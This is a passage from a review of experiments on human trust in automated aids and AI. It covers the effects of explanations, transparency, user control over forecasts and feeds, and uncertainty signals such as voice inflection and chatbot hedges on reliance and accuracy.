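Transparency had no significant effect across all learners, so the usual summary, that a medium amount produces the most trust, is too simple. The gap between disappointed learners and the others closed in the second group partly because disappointed learners scored 0.70 higher than those who saw only the grade, and partly because the other learners scored 0.48 lower. Kizilcec treats the second difference as no change, and with so few people in each group it may well be chance. One of the four questions asked how well people understood the grading, so an explanation could raise the score without making anyone more willing to trust the result.

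The original grades were also the only information learners could use to check the algorithm's work. A learner who saw that the algorithm had lowered four peers' high marks might have had good reason to object. Without an independent measure of each grade's accuracy, the experiment can't show whether the extra detail caused undertrust or corrected overtrust.

Oduor (2006), in *The Effects of Automated Decision Aid Reliability and Algorithm Modality*, asked people to manage a simulated city with an aid of high or low reliability. At each reliability level, some people saw the aid's algorithm as text, some saw it as a diagram and some didn't see it, so the experiment could separate the effect of seeing the algorithm from the effect of the aid's reliability. Displaying the algorithm affected both reported trust and performance, and it affected trust in either format. People's trust was also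 directly influenced by how reliable they thought the aid was.

### Explanations with no content

If people trust a system more just because it comes with an explanation, an empty explanation should raise their trust too. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, took this idea from an experiment by Langer and colleagues at a library copy machine. When a researcher asked to go first with a few pages, 60% of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

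Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a mock nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw real explanations of what the app calculated and how certain it was.

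| Number of people out of 10 who | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations seem to have given people a feeling of understanding as well as trust. The change in behaviour is less certain. If explanations made no difference, a split as uneven as 0 against 4 between two groups of ten would still occur about 9% of the time. The researchers did not test the results statistically, and all the participants had a background in information technology.

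The empty explanations did have some content. One told people that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. This gives no reason to believe the algorithm, but it promises the best result, which the people who chose the salad said they wanted for the mother. They may have responded to that promise, whereas the people in the copy-machine experiment responded to the word "because". Testing an app that makes the same promise without an explanation could separate these two effects.

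In another experiment, unhelpful explanations had the opposite effect. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with help from an AI, whether a song had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. They tested "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but don't reflect how the AI reached its prediction. People who saw these explanations were less likely to follow the AI, and participants tended towards their own intuitive choices.

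People usually have an opinion about a song, and an explanation gives them something to disagree with. They may find less to dispute in a calorie calculation. An empty explanation might therefore raise trust most among people who don't expect to understand the subject. Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Without the empty ones, researchers can't tell whether a rise in trust came from an explanation's content or from its mere presence.

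### Reasons that people can check

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, found that a more transparent display can improve decisions without raising trust. In their crossed experiment, 193 people each completed 120 simulated missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles each time based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. Thunderstorms and other hazards on the map changed these figures.

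An aid called the Recommender suggested one vehicle as Plan A and listed the other as Plan B. It was right in either 65% or 90% of missions, and it erred by overlooking a hazard or miscalculating the hazard's effect. Both versions of the display showed the aid's final scores for each vehicle. The more transparent version also showed which hazards the aid had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each one. People could check this against the map and see if a hazard was missing or a number was wrong. After every mission, they learned whether the aid had been right.

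| Measure | Less transparent | More transparent | 65% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when Plan A was right | 88% | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| Seconds per correct decision | 18.0 | 13.5 | 17.2 | 14.3 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perceived usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 68.7 |
| Rated trust (1 to 5) | No significant difference | No significant difference | 2.30 | 3.14 |

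With the less transparent display, people responded correctly to good advice less often when the aid was unreliable, but reliability made no significant difference with the more transparent display. The more transparent display let people see that a recommendation was sound even if the aid had often been wrong before, so they had less reason to reject it.

The extra detail did not help people catch bad advice from the more reliable aid. They rejected 65% of its wrong plans with the more transparent display and 67% with the less transparent one. With the more transparent display, they rejected 76% of the less reliable aid's wrong plans. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people looked less closely at the details when the aid was usually right, but the researchers didn't track what people looked at, so this is a guess. The more reliable aid also suggested a wrong plan at most 12 times per person,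 so its rejection rates are imprecise.

When the aid's advice was good, a response counted as correct only if the person chose Plan A and also correctly said whether the aid's information was accurate. Sometimes the aid miscalculated but still recommended the right vehicle. The rise from 88% to 94% may therefore partly reflect people getting better at spotting these miscalculations, and the two percentages can't be used to calculate d'.

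Trust may have stayed the same, even though the display helped so much, because showing every step makes an aid's mistakes as visible as its good work. People could also have used the display to judge each recommendation separately, without changing their opinion of the aid as a whole. A study that measured only trust would have missed the display's benefit. For a designer who cares about good decisions, this result is better than higher trust ratings with no change in accuracy.

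Reliability had a large effect on trust, but experience with the aid may not explain all of it, because the researchers also told one group that the aid was "only reasonably reliable" and the other that it was "highly reliable". In Spain and Bliss's radar experiment, a description alone changed how people used an aid.

Gegoff and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that varied both reliability and transparency. In one, which used a simulated swarm of uncrewed vehicles, transparency improved trust and the accuracy of people's decisions, whether the aid was right 70% or 90% of the time. In the other, people monitored a simulated team of soldiers that included an automated member, and only reliability affected trust.

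Conversely, an explanation can raise trust without changing decisions. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes an aid that was right 87% of the time. People rated their trust at 5.49 out of 7 when the aid came with an explanation and 5.03 when it didn't. But they followed its advice about equally often (88% and 86%), and the explanation didn't change how often they followed wrong advice.

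Across both groups, people agreed with the aid in 87% of all cases and in 71% of the cases where it was wrong, which implies that they accepted about 89% of its correct advice. They therefore had some ability to spot its errors (a d' of roughly 0.7), but the explanation raised their trust without improving that ability.

Whether people use an explanation to check advice may depend on how much effort it saves them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos and colleagues noticed that earlier experiments had often used tasks where explanations were little help. On easy tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive, people could do the work themselves. On hard tasks, the explanation was often as difficult to understand as the task.

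Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people overrelied on the AI, and in some conditions explanations reduced overreliance.

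This account fits the vehicle experiment fairly well. The detailed display made checking faster because people could compare a few numbers with a map instead of calculating every score from scratch. But checking is less useful when an aid is nearly always right, which may be why people still missed its rare errors. As a hypothetical example, if a check takes five seconds and always catches any error, someone who checks everything spends about 14 seconds per error found with an aid that is wrong in 35 of 100 cases, and 50 seconds with one that is wrong in 10 of 100. People who save their effort for the less reliable aid may be acting sensibly, unless a missed error would be very harmful.

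### Feedback on past performance

People can also judge a system by its record without knowing how it works. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* describes further results from Dzindolet's research. Participants who had gained experience with an aid trusted it less, even when it performed better than they did. But they stopped underusing it when they received continuous feedback comparing its performance with their own, even though they didn't see its individual decisions.

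Showing people their own score alongside an aid's helps them decide whether to use the aid at all. Suppose someone working alone gets 75 of 100 cases right and an aid gets 85 right. If they notice only the aid's 15 errors, they may ignore it and stay at 75, but if they see both scores, they can follow it and get 85. Their reliance is then better calibrated, but they still accept all 15 of the aid's errors, because an overall score doesn't show which cases the aid will get wrong.

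Telling people about a system's record can also raise their trust in it, whether that record is good or bad. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people used a system that identified targets automatically. Those who were told its false-alarm rate (how often it reported a target that wasn't there) trusted it more than those who weren't. Trust was no lower when the rate was high than when it was low.

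This isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers kept overall reliability the same, so a system with more false alarms missed fewer targets. Its users should be more sceptical when it reports a target and less sceptical when it reports nothing. A single trust rating can't capture that adjustment, which Lee and See would call specificity. But people may also have trusted the system more just because someone had been open with them about its faults.

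*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models (2019)* examines how a model's stated accuracy on earlier data and the accuracy people observe in use affect their trust. It measures trust with ratings and by how often people change their predictions to match the model's. Researchers need to distinguish stated from observed accuracy because designers can display a high figure next to any model, and users can't tell whether it applies to their own cases until they see some results.

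### Citations and displayed reasoning

Chatbots based on large language models can produce an explanation as easily as an answer. The explanation usually argues that the answer is correct rather than describing how the model arrived at it. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* warns that a fluent explanation may make an answer seem more credible even when the underlying reasoning is weak. Designers of older decision aids chose what to explain and could test it in advance, but a chatbot writes a new explanation every time and can write a persuasive justification for its own error.

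In Li and Aral's experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search*, merely including links to sources raised trust. Links seem safer because people can open them and read the source, but a link may also make people feel that they don't need to open it.

The balance between these two effects determines whether links help. Suppose that users accept 50% of an AI search tool's wrong answers when it shows no links. The company then adds links. One user in ten opens them and catches every error, while the other nine feel reassured and accept 60% of the wrong answers. Together they accept

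0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%

of the wrong answers, which is more than before. With these numbers, links reduce the number of accepted errors only if more than one user in six opens them.

Even this assumes that everyone who opens a link recognises the error, which is optimistic because visiting websites didn't predict better accuracy on the hard questions in *The Decision to Verify*. The linked page may also be wrong, or discuss the subject without supporting the specific claim. A link to the exact passage would be quicker to check than a link to a long document.

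In *When Should I Trust This?*, the effect of the labels faded once people found out which answers were wrong. The reassuring effect of links may fade in the same way, but most people who look something up never find out whether the answer was wrong.

Some chatbots also display reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. These steps are useful when a person can check one of them more easily than the answer. For example, if a chatbot lists the fares and hotel prices behind the total cost of a trip, a traveller can spot a missing flight. But if it explains in five fluent steps why two medicines are safe to take together, a patient without medical training may be unable to check any of them, and so be no better able to reject a wrong answer.

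Researchers could apply the comparison that Eiband and colleagues recommend by showing people the same correct and incorrect answers with the model's actual steps, with plausible filler of the same length, or with no steps. If people accepted wrong answers as often with the real steps as with the filler, and less often with no steps, the displayed reasoning would be reassuring them without helping them check the answers.

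## Experiments on how much control the user has

Users who notice a system's mistake can act on it only if the system lets them intervene. Researchers have varied how much users can intervene in cruise control, forecasting models, a simulated crane and social media feeds.

### Levels of automation

Researchers often rank automated systems by how much they do without a person. Take a bank's program for spotting fraud. At a low level, it informs a clerk that a payment looks unusual. At a higher level, it recommends blocking the payment. Higher still, it blocks the payment after a minute unless the clerk vetoes this, and at the top it acts alone. (The two lists in Guyton's etiquette experiment differed in a similar way, since only the ranked one recommended a pair.)

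The National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022) criticises the way of thinking about automation that has dominated discussion for four decades, because it assumes that more automation always means less control. But a programmable thermostat automates the heating and gives people more control over the temperature of their homes.

Control is hard to vary by itself, because moving up a level also changes the person's job. A clerk who receives a warning has to investigate, while a clerk with a veto has to decide within a time limit whether to use it. The joint accuracy of person and program also changes, even when the program's own reliability stays the same. Suppose the program judges 90 of 100 payments correctly. If the clerk overrules 6 of its 10 errors and 2 of its 90 correct decisions, the final decision is correct for 94 payments. If the clerk overrules the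 same 6 errors but 20 correct decisions, that number falls to 76.

If people rely more on a system they can control, there are at least three possible reasons. They may expect to correct its errors, as when a clerk releases a payment that the program wrongly blocked. Trying the system may also be less risky because they can switch it off later. Or control may only make them feel that they have influence, as when a clerk presses "confirm" on every case and never changes anything.

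| Explanation | Would a tiny control, openly described, work almost as well as a large one? | Would control appeal to people who know they can't spot errors? | Would joint results beat the system's own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | No | No | Yes, if people change the right cases |
| Lower stakes | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Feeling of influence | Yes | Yes | No |

Giving people a control that secretly does nothing may not show why a sense of control affects trust. People who believe the control works may at the same time expect to correct errors, think they can back out and feel influential, and any of these could change their trust.

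### Cruise control that informs or takes over

In *Trust in smart systems* (2012), Verberne, Ham and Midden found that trust in adaptive cruise control, which manages a car's speed, depended on how much the system took over and on whether it shared the driver's goals. One of those goals was safety, so people may simply have trusted the safer system. The researchers therefore left safety out when they repeated the experiment in *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads*.

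In one experiment, 61 people ranked comfort, energy efficiency and speed by importance, then read descriptions of three systems. The first told the driver when and how hard to brake or accelerate. The second braked and accelerated itself and told the driver about it. The third also braked and accelerated itself, but told the driver nothing. All three systems followed the participant's own ranking of the goals for half the participants and the reverse ranking for the other half.

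On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 4.78 for the system that only informed, 4.10 for the one that acted and informed, and 3.65 for the one that acted silently. Letting the system control the pedals lowered trust by 0.68 points when it still gave information, and removing the information lowered it by another 0.45. But people did not find the system that only informed significantly more acceptable than either of the others. They may have trusted it more because less was at stake, since a driver can ignore bad advice about braking, whereas a system that brakes by itself can cause a crash. The ratings also fit the explanation that people trust a system more when they can correct its errors. Nobody drove, so the ratings don't show how much people would rely on each system.

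Systems that shared the driver's goals scored 4.40 for trust, compared with 3.95 for those that didn't. This difference was significant only in a one-tailed test, which assumes the direction of the effect in advance. The usual two-tailed test gives a p of about 0.07. The difference in acceptability was clearer.

Shared goals might make up for a loss of control, because a driver has less need to overrule a car that pursues the same goals. They should then matter most when the system acts alone, but the researchers found no such interaction, though with 61 people they could easily have missed one. It is also debatable whether goals count as a design feature separate from reliability. A car that saves fuel when its driver is in a hurry may work perfectly and still fail to help the driver, and Lee and See define trust in terms of help in reaching a goal.

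### Forecasts that people can adjust

The best evidence on how user control affects reliance comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). Algorithm aversion is their term for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do.

Participants used nine facts about each of a set of real high school students to predict the student's percentile on a mathematics test, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Before they started, the researchers told them that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average and asked them to choose between using it and using only their own forecasts. Everyone was offered the same model, but participants differed in how far they could change its forecasts if they chose it.

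| Changes allowed | Chose the model, laboratory experiment | Chose the model, online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles per forecast | – | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles per forecast | – | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles per forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |

The laboratory experiment had 288 participants and the online one had 816. In both, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors on average than people who couldn't, because more of them used the model.

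A feeling of influence fits the online result better than error correction or lower stakes. Almost as many people accepted a limit of 2 percentiles on their adjustments as a limit of 10, and those with the limit of 2 adjusted forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. Even moving every forecast the full 2 percentiles in the right direction would cut an average error of 17.5 only to 15.5, which earned the same bonus under the payment rule. Such a small change also hardly lowers the stakes.

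But each participant saw only one limit and had nothing to compare it with, so some may have overestimated how much an adjustment of up to 2 percentiles would help. Telling people the most their adjustments could gain, before they choose, would show whether they want to correct errors or just want a say. The model would lose its appeal if they wanted to correct errors, but not if they wanted a say.

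People relied more on the model in these two experiments, but their stated confidence in it did not differ notably. The effect also extends to forecasts made by other people. In a further experiment, being able to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share of people who chose an algorithm over their own judgement from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

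A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether the preference lasts once people have experience with a method. The researchers assigned everyone a method for ten forecasts, told them how large their errors had been, and let them choose a method for ten more. People who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with their method, and those who could adjust it by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could adjust it without limit.

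In the next round, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it without changes, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use its forecasts unchanged. Being able to adjust the model seems to have improved people's opinion of it relative to themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may have another cause. The people who couldn't change anything made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they never found out how badly they would have done.

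The adjustments did not make the forecasts better. In the first round, where people were randomly assigned to a method, those who had to accept the model's forecasts made significantly smaller errors than those who could change them freely. Errors in the group with a limit of 10 were in between and not significantly different from either group's. People could not tell which forecasts needed changing well enough to improve on the model, so control increased their reliance on it with no sign that they got better at telling good forecasts from bad ones.

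The participants had only the same nine facts as the model. Control might do more for people who have information the model wasn't given. A teacher who knows that a student was ill on the day of the test has a good reason to lower the forecast, but a tight limit on adjustments would restrict that change.

### Controls that fix errors and controls that do nothing

In some tasks, people can see and correct the automation's errors. Roy and colleagues (*Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better*, 2019) varied how accurate an automated method was and how easily people could change its result by hand. The 750 participants played a game in which they could use the automation or do the task manually. *Automation*, a textbook chapter on human-computer interaction, describes the game as work with a simulated crane. When manual control was easy, people's satisfaction stayed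 the same even when the automation was very inaccurate.

This apparently poor resolution may be sensible, because users have much less reason to care which machine they have when they can fix errors quickly. Suppose one crane puts 90% of loads in the right place and another manages 40%. If a repair takes a minute, errors add an average of 6 seconds per load with the better crane and 36 seconds with the worse one. If good controls cut the repair to 5 seconds, errors add 0.5 and 3 seconds, so the difference between the cranes shrinks from 30 seconds per load to 2.5.

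Error correction can therefore explain this result without any illusion. Lower stakes can too, because an error that takes 5 seconds to fix matters little. However, the measure was satisfaction rather than trust. Someone can be satisfied with an inaccurate crane because its errors are easy to correct, and still not trust it to place a load unattended.

When a control is fake, a feeling of influence is the more natural explanation for its effect. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not match what they had asked for, users often blamed themselves. But in everyday use, real settings made little difference to people's satisfaction with their feeds.

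Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, tested again whether a fake slider makes users more satisfied. They had 762 American adults each browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that showed random batches of posts, and some had no slider. The earlier experiment had found that the fake slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. In the new one, the largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points.

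One reason may be that the original slider was of some use. The earlier feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider brought up new ones, even if they were random. Participants in the later experiment could see new posts by scrolling.

Hsu and colleagues also looked for the cause of the remaining effect. To test whether clicking is satisfying in itself, they gave some people a button that only swapped the first two conversations in the feed, and it had no practical effect on satisfaction. A random order without a slider didn't help either. Only people who had moved a slider, real or fake, seemed slightly more satisfied, which suggests that they expected it to improve the feed and judged the feed accordingly. This comparison is less secure than one between randomly assigned groups, because people chose whether to use the slider and about 70% of those who had one never touched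 it.

In a smaller follow-up with regular Twitter users, people who had a slider but left it alone reported feeling more in control than people without one, but they did not enjoy the feed more. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) found a similar mismatch between sense of control and preference in a study of TikTok's feed. Making people press play, instead of starting each video automatically, increased their sense of agency, but the change they liked best was dividing the feed into pages, which had subtler measured effects.

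These studies of feeds measured only how satisfied or in control users felt, and the users had little to lose, as with the simulated cash machine. The forecasting experiments are better evidence that a feeling of influence affects reliance, because participants risked their own bonuses when they relied on the model.

### More use, less accuracy

If people use a system more when they can change its output, and their changes make the output worse, the overall result could go either way. Figures from Dietvorst and colleagues give a rough idea of the balance. In the second round of their third experiment, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who used only their own forecasts, 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 17.9 for those who could adjust it by up to 10, and 20.25 for those who could adjust it freely. In the online experiment, a little control raised use of the model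 from 47% to about 70%. Combining the two gives these average errors:

no changes allowed: 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 ≈ 21.5

limited changes: 0.70 × 17.9 + 0.30 × 24.5 ≈ 19.9

free changes: 0.70 × 20.25 + 0.30 × 24.5 ≈ 21.5

On these assumptions, limited control helps, but with free control, users' bad adjustments cancel out the benefit of greater use. People chose their own methods in the second round, so the error figures partly reflect which people chose each method. Free control might also attract more than 70% of people.

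In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 participants a prediction task and a choice between recommendations from an algorithm and from another participant who was equally accurate. Some had to hand over the decision completely, while others could monitor and adjust the recommendation. Participants preferred the algorithm 66% of the time, and the option to adjust raised this preference by 7 percentage points. But they were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, and decisions became less accurate overall.

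This is direct evidence against the idea that control works because people correct errors, although participants may still have believed that they would correct them. The rise in use was also much smaller than in the forecasting experiments, perhaps because the alternative was another person's advice instead of the participant's own judgement, so choosing it would not have given participants a say in the decision.

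Seeing a system's answer before making a judgement may draw people towards that answer. In the laboratory experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely ended up 8 percentiles away from the model on average, while people who forecast without seeing them ended up almost 19 away. Being drawn towards the model helped because it forecast better than they did, but the same pull does harm when the advice is wrong. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system, given either before or after their own judgement, and found that incorrect support affected their decisions.

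Organisations may want a person in charge even if accuracy suffers. According to Kandul et al. (2023), human control serves both to prevent a system's mistakes and to make sure that someone is responsible for them. Because of this responsibility, control may not always lower the stakes for the user. A clerk who can veto the fraud program's decisions can limit the damage from its errors, but may also have to answer for every error that gets through. Control could then make the clerk warier of the program.

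The same trade-off applies to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking travel or sending emails, when they ask for approval before acting. Suppose an agent gets 5% of tasks wrong. Without an approval step, a wary user gives it 20 of 100 tasks and does the rest by hand, and the agent makes 1 error. With an approval step, the user gives it 80 tasks and catches 1 of its 4 errors, leaving 3. If the user gets 10% of tasks wrong by hand, total errors fall from 9 to 5. If the user gets only 2% wrong, they rise from 2.6 to 3.4. An approval step that catches few errors therefore helps people who are worse at the job than the agent and can harm those who are better at it.

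## Experiments on signals that the system may be wrong

An approval step does little good if users can't tell which cases need a closer look, and an error signal can help them tell. The signal might be a hesitant tone of voice, a bar on a dashboard or the words "I'm not sure" before an answer, as long as it varies with the chance that the system is wrong. The invented signal in the earlier worked example raised d' from 0.57 to 1.91. Real signals have produced both larger and much smaller gains.

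### A voice that reveals errors

Carter and colleagues compared informative and uninformative features in one experiment to test their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model. In this model, trust is a person's confidence that they can predict a system's errors. They recruited 98 students and analysed data from 93, excluding three who failed attention checks and two who took more than two hours. The students looked through a simulated submarine periscope at 96 ships, one for each combination of two types of ship, eight headings, two distances and three levels of visibility.

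An aid named SAM gave each ship's type and heading. Students either accepted this advice or entered their own answer, and then learned whether they were right. SAM was right about 48 of the 96 ships. For each of the other 48, it got only the type or only the heading wrong.

SAM appeared to some students as a humanoid robot and to others as a camera lens. It spoke in one of three versions of the same man's voice. The first was flat. The second rose on either the type or the heading, chosen at random, and fell on the other. The third rose, as if asking a question, on whichever part of the advice was wrong and fell on whatever was right.

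| Measure | Camera eye | Robot avatar | Flat voice | Random inflection | Meaningful inflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated trust | 4.93 | 4.93 | 4.55 | 4.90 | 5.39 |
| Discrimination (d') | 2.87 | 3.06 | 2.06 | 2.16 | 4.54 |
| Confidence in accepted advice (1 to 7) | 5.17 | 5.36 | 4.99 | 4.97 | 5.79 |

If people rejected right advice as often as they accepted wrong advice, a d' of 4.54 would mean that they accepted about 99% of the right advice and 1% of the wrong advice. A d' of 2.06 would mean that they accepted about 85% of the right advice and 15% of the wrong advice.

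This difference was much smaller in the trust ratings. Ratings were clearly higher with the meaningful voice than with the flat one, but there was almost no evidence that they differed between the meaningful and random voices. As with the more transparent vehicle display, researchers who used only a questionnaire could have missed most of the benefit.

This result is close to the best that any error signal could produce. The voice always indicated correctly whether SAM was right and, when it was wrong, which part of the advice was at fault. The students who heard it had learned what the inflections meant and practised until they could tell them apart. The experiment shows how well people can use a perfect signal after training, but not how they would cope with an imperfect, unexplained one.

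The other students could also have predicted SAM's errors. SAM was always right in clear conditions, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. It was also right about 67% of near ships and 33% of distant ones. Together, these figures imply that in haze it was right about every near ship and wrong about every distant one. Anyone who worked this out could have told right advice from wrong every time without listening to the voice. The researchers had told everyone that SAM performed poorly in haze and worst in fog, especially at long range.

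Students without the meaningful voice seem to have used only part of this pattern. Someone who accepted every answer in clear conditions, rejected every answer in fog and guessed in haze would accept 40 of the 48 right answers and 8 of the 48 wrong ones. That person's d' would be 1.93, close to the 2.06 and 2.16 in these two groups. The meaningful voice may have helped largely because people who heard it didn't have to work out how visibility and distance combined.

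Carter and colleagues also predicted that only students with the meaningful voice would get better at using SAM. Between the first and last 16 ships, d' rose from 3.16 to 3.85 with the meaningful voice, from 1.63 to 2.13 with the flat voice, and from 1.59 to 1.70 with random inflection. When the researchers tested each group separately, they found strong evidence of improvement only with the meaningful voice. But their analysis of all the groups together favoured a model in which the groups did not improve at different rates. (These figures are lower than the overall d' of 4.54, perhaps because researchers have to adjust d' for perfect scores, and the adjustment matters more with only 16 ships.)

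The identical trust ratings are weaker evidence about appearance than they seem, because students rated the avatar no more humanlike than the camera eye. In a follow-up survey, 17 people who saw both images found the avatar more humanlike, so the difference may be obvious only when people can compare the two. SAM also had a man's name and voice in every version, so the experiment didn't test what happens when designers add a face to an otherwise plain aid, as Pak and colleagues did with their diabetes app.

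Carter and colleagues think their results support the idea that predictability matters more than reliability for calibrating trust. They note that SAM's 50% reliability was well below the 70% that researchers have traditionally thought necessary for people to trust automation. But SAM was equally reliable in every version, so the experiment can't show which matters more. An experiment that varied both could, by giving some students a more accurate SAM with a flat voice.

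### Confidence displays for pilots and drivers

An error signal can also be a display that updates as conditions change. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested one with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped the pilots detect and handle ice forming on the aircraft during 28 approaches. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the rest saw continually updated information about its confidence.

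The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. When their first response to the ice didn't work, they were also more likely to reverse it. The display may therefore have helped them recover from bad advice as well as avoid it.

Researchers have tried similar displays in partly automated cars. Beller and colleagues (2013) tested the shrugging cartoon figure that Carter and colleagues mention. Drivers who saw it reported more trust, responded faster and used the automation more appropriately. Helldin and colleagues (2013) instead showed uncertainty as seven bars in the instrument cluster. Drivers with the bars took over from the car faster and could spend longer on other tasks.

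*Automation Transparency* reports a later simulator experiment in which drivers who received uncertainty information calibrated their trust better, adjusted where they looked to the level of uncertainty, and took over control more safely. But the visual display also increased their workload and made it harder for them to do other things.

The two results on other tasks may be compatible, since the effect may depend largely on whether people have to look for the signal. Drivers can read a message if they trust a display to show when the car needs help, but not if they have to keep checking it. A voice like SAM's reaches drivers who are looking elsewhere, though it would be annoying if it spoke at every bend.

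### Chatbots that say "I'm not sure"

Chatbots can put doubt into words, which people interpret in broadly sensible ways. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with a particular phrase:

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
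| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the order of neighbouring phrases could easily be due to chance. The trivia task was also simulated and did not use real model answers, according to Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

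People took "I would answer it's" about as seriously as "I'm fairly sure it's", even though the first phrase expresses no particular certainty. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly states that people take statements as confident when they contain no sign of doubt. A chatbot that rarely hedges will therefore seem sure of almost everything it says.

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how hedges affect decisions. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them look anything up. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. Some of these participants saw hedges on half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

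| Measure | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with general hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Final answer was correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

With first-person hedges, people trusted the AI less and got more answers right. A designer who aimed for high trust ratings would have removed the feature that helped users most. General hedges had weaker effects on agreement and accuracy that were not statistically significant. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the AI, but general hedges did not, so the drop seems to have come from the first-person wording and not just from the admission of doubt.

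The researchers placed the hedges on right and wrong answers at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was wrong. According to the Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model, such a cue shouldn't help people tell good advice from bad. But the averages in the table imply that people accepted about 95% of right answers and 67% of wrong ones without hedges, and about 98% and 52% with first-person hedges. This calculation is rough because the averages are estimates from statistical models, but it agrees with an analysis by Kim and colleagues, which attributes the gain in accuracy to people accepting fewer wrong answers.

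This is probably because the hedges prompted people to check. People who saw first-person hedges said they had based their final answer partly on their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Searching could reveal which answers were wrong, which the hedges didn't do. People were also about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), so occasional hedges may have made them more careful with every answer.

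This benefit depends on users having another source to check and on the AI often being wrong. People with no AI did at least as well as any other group, because 93% of them searched the internet themselves and they had no wrong AI answers to mislead them. If an AI were right 95% of the time, nearly all random hedges would fall on right answers, and users would spend time confirming answers that were already correct.

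### How well models know their own errors

A hedge can help users spot errors only if something in the system varies with the chance of an error. For language models, researchers often use the probability the model assigns to its answer. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.46 to answer C and splits the rest among A, B and D, its confidence in C is 46%. Users normally see only the text, which may sound certain at any level of confidence.

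Steyvers and colleagues measured how much information users miss in this way. In their two main experiments, 301 people read a model's answer and explanation for each of 40 questions and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

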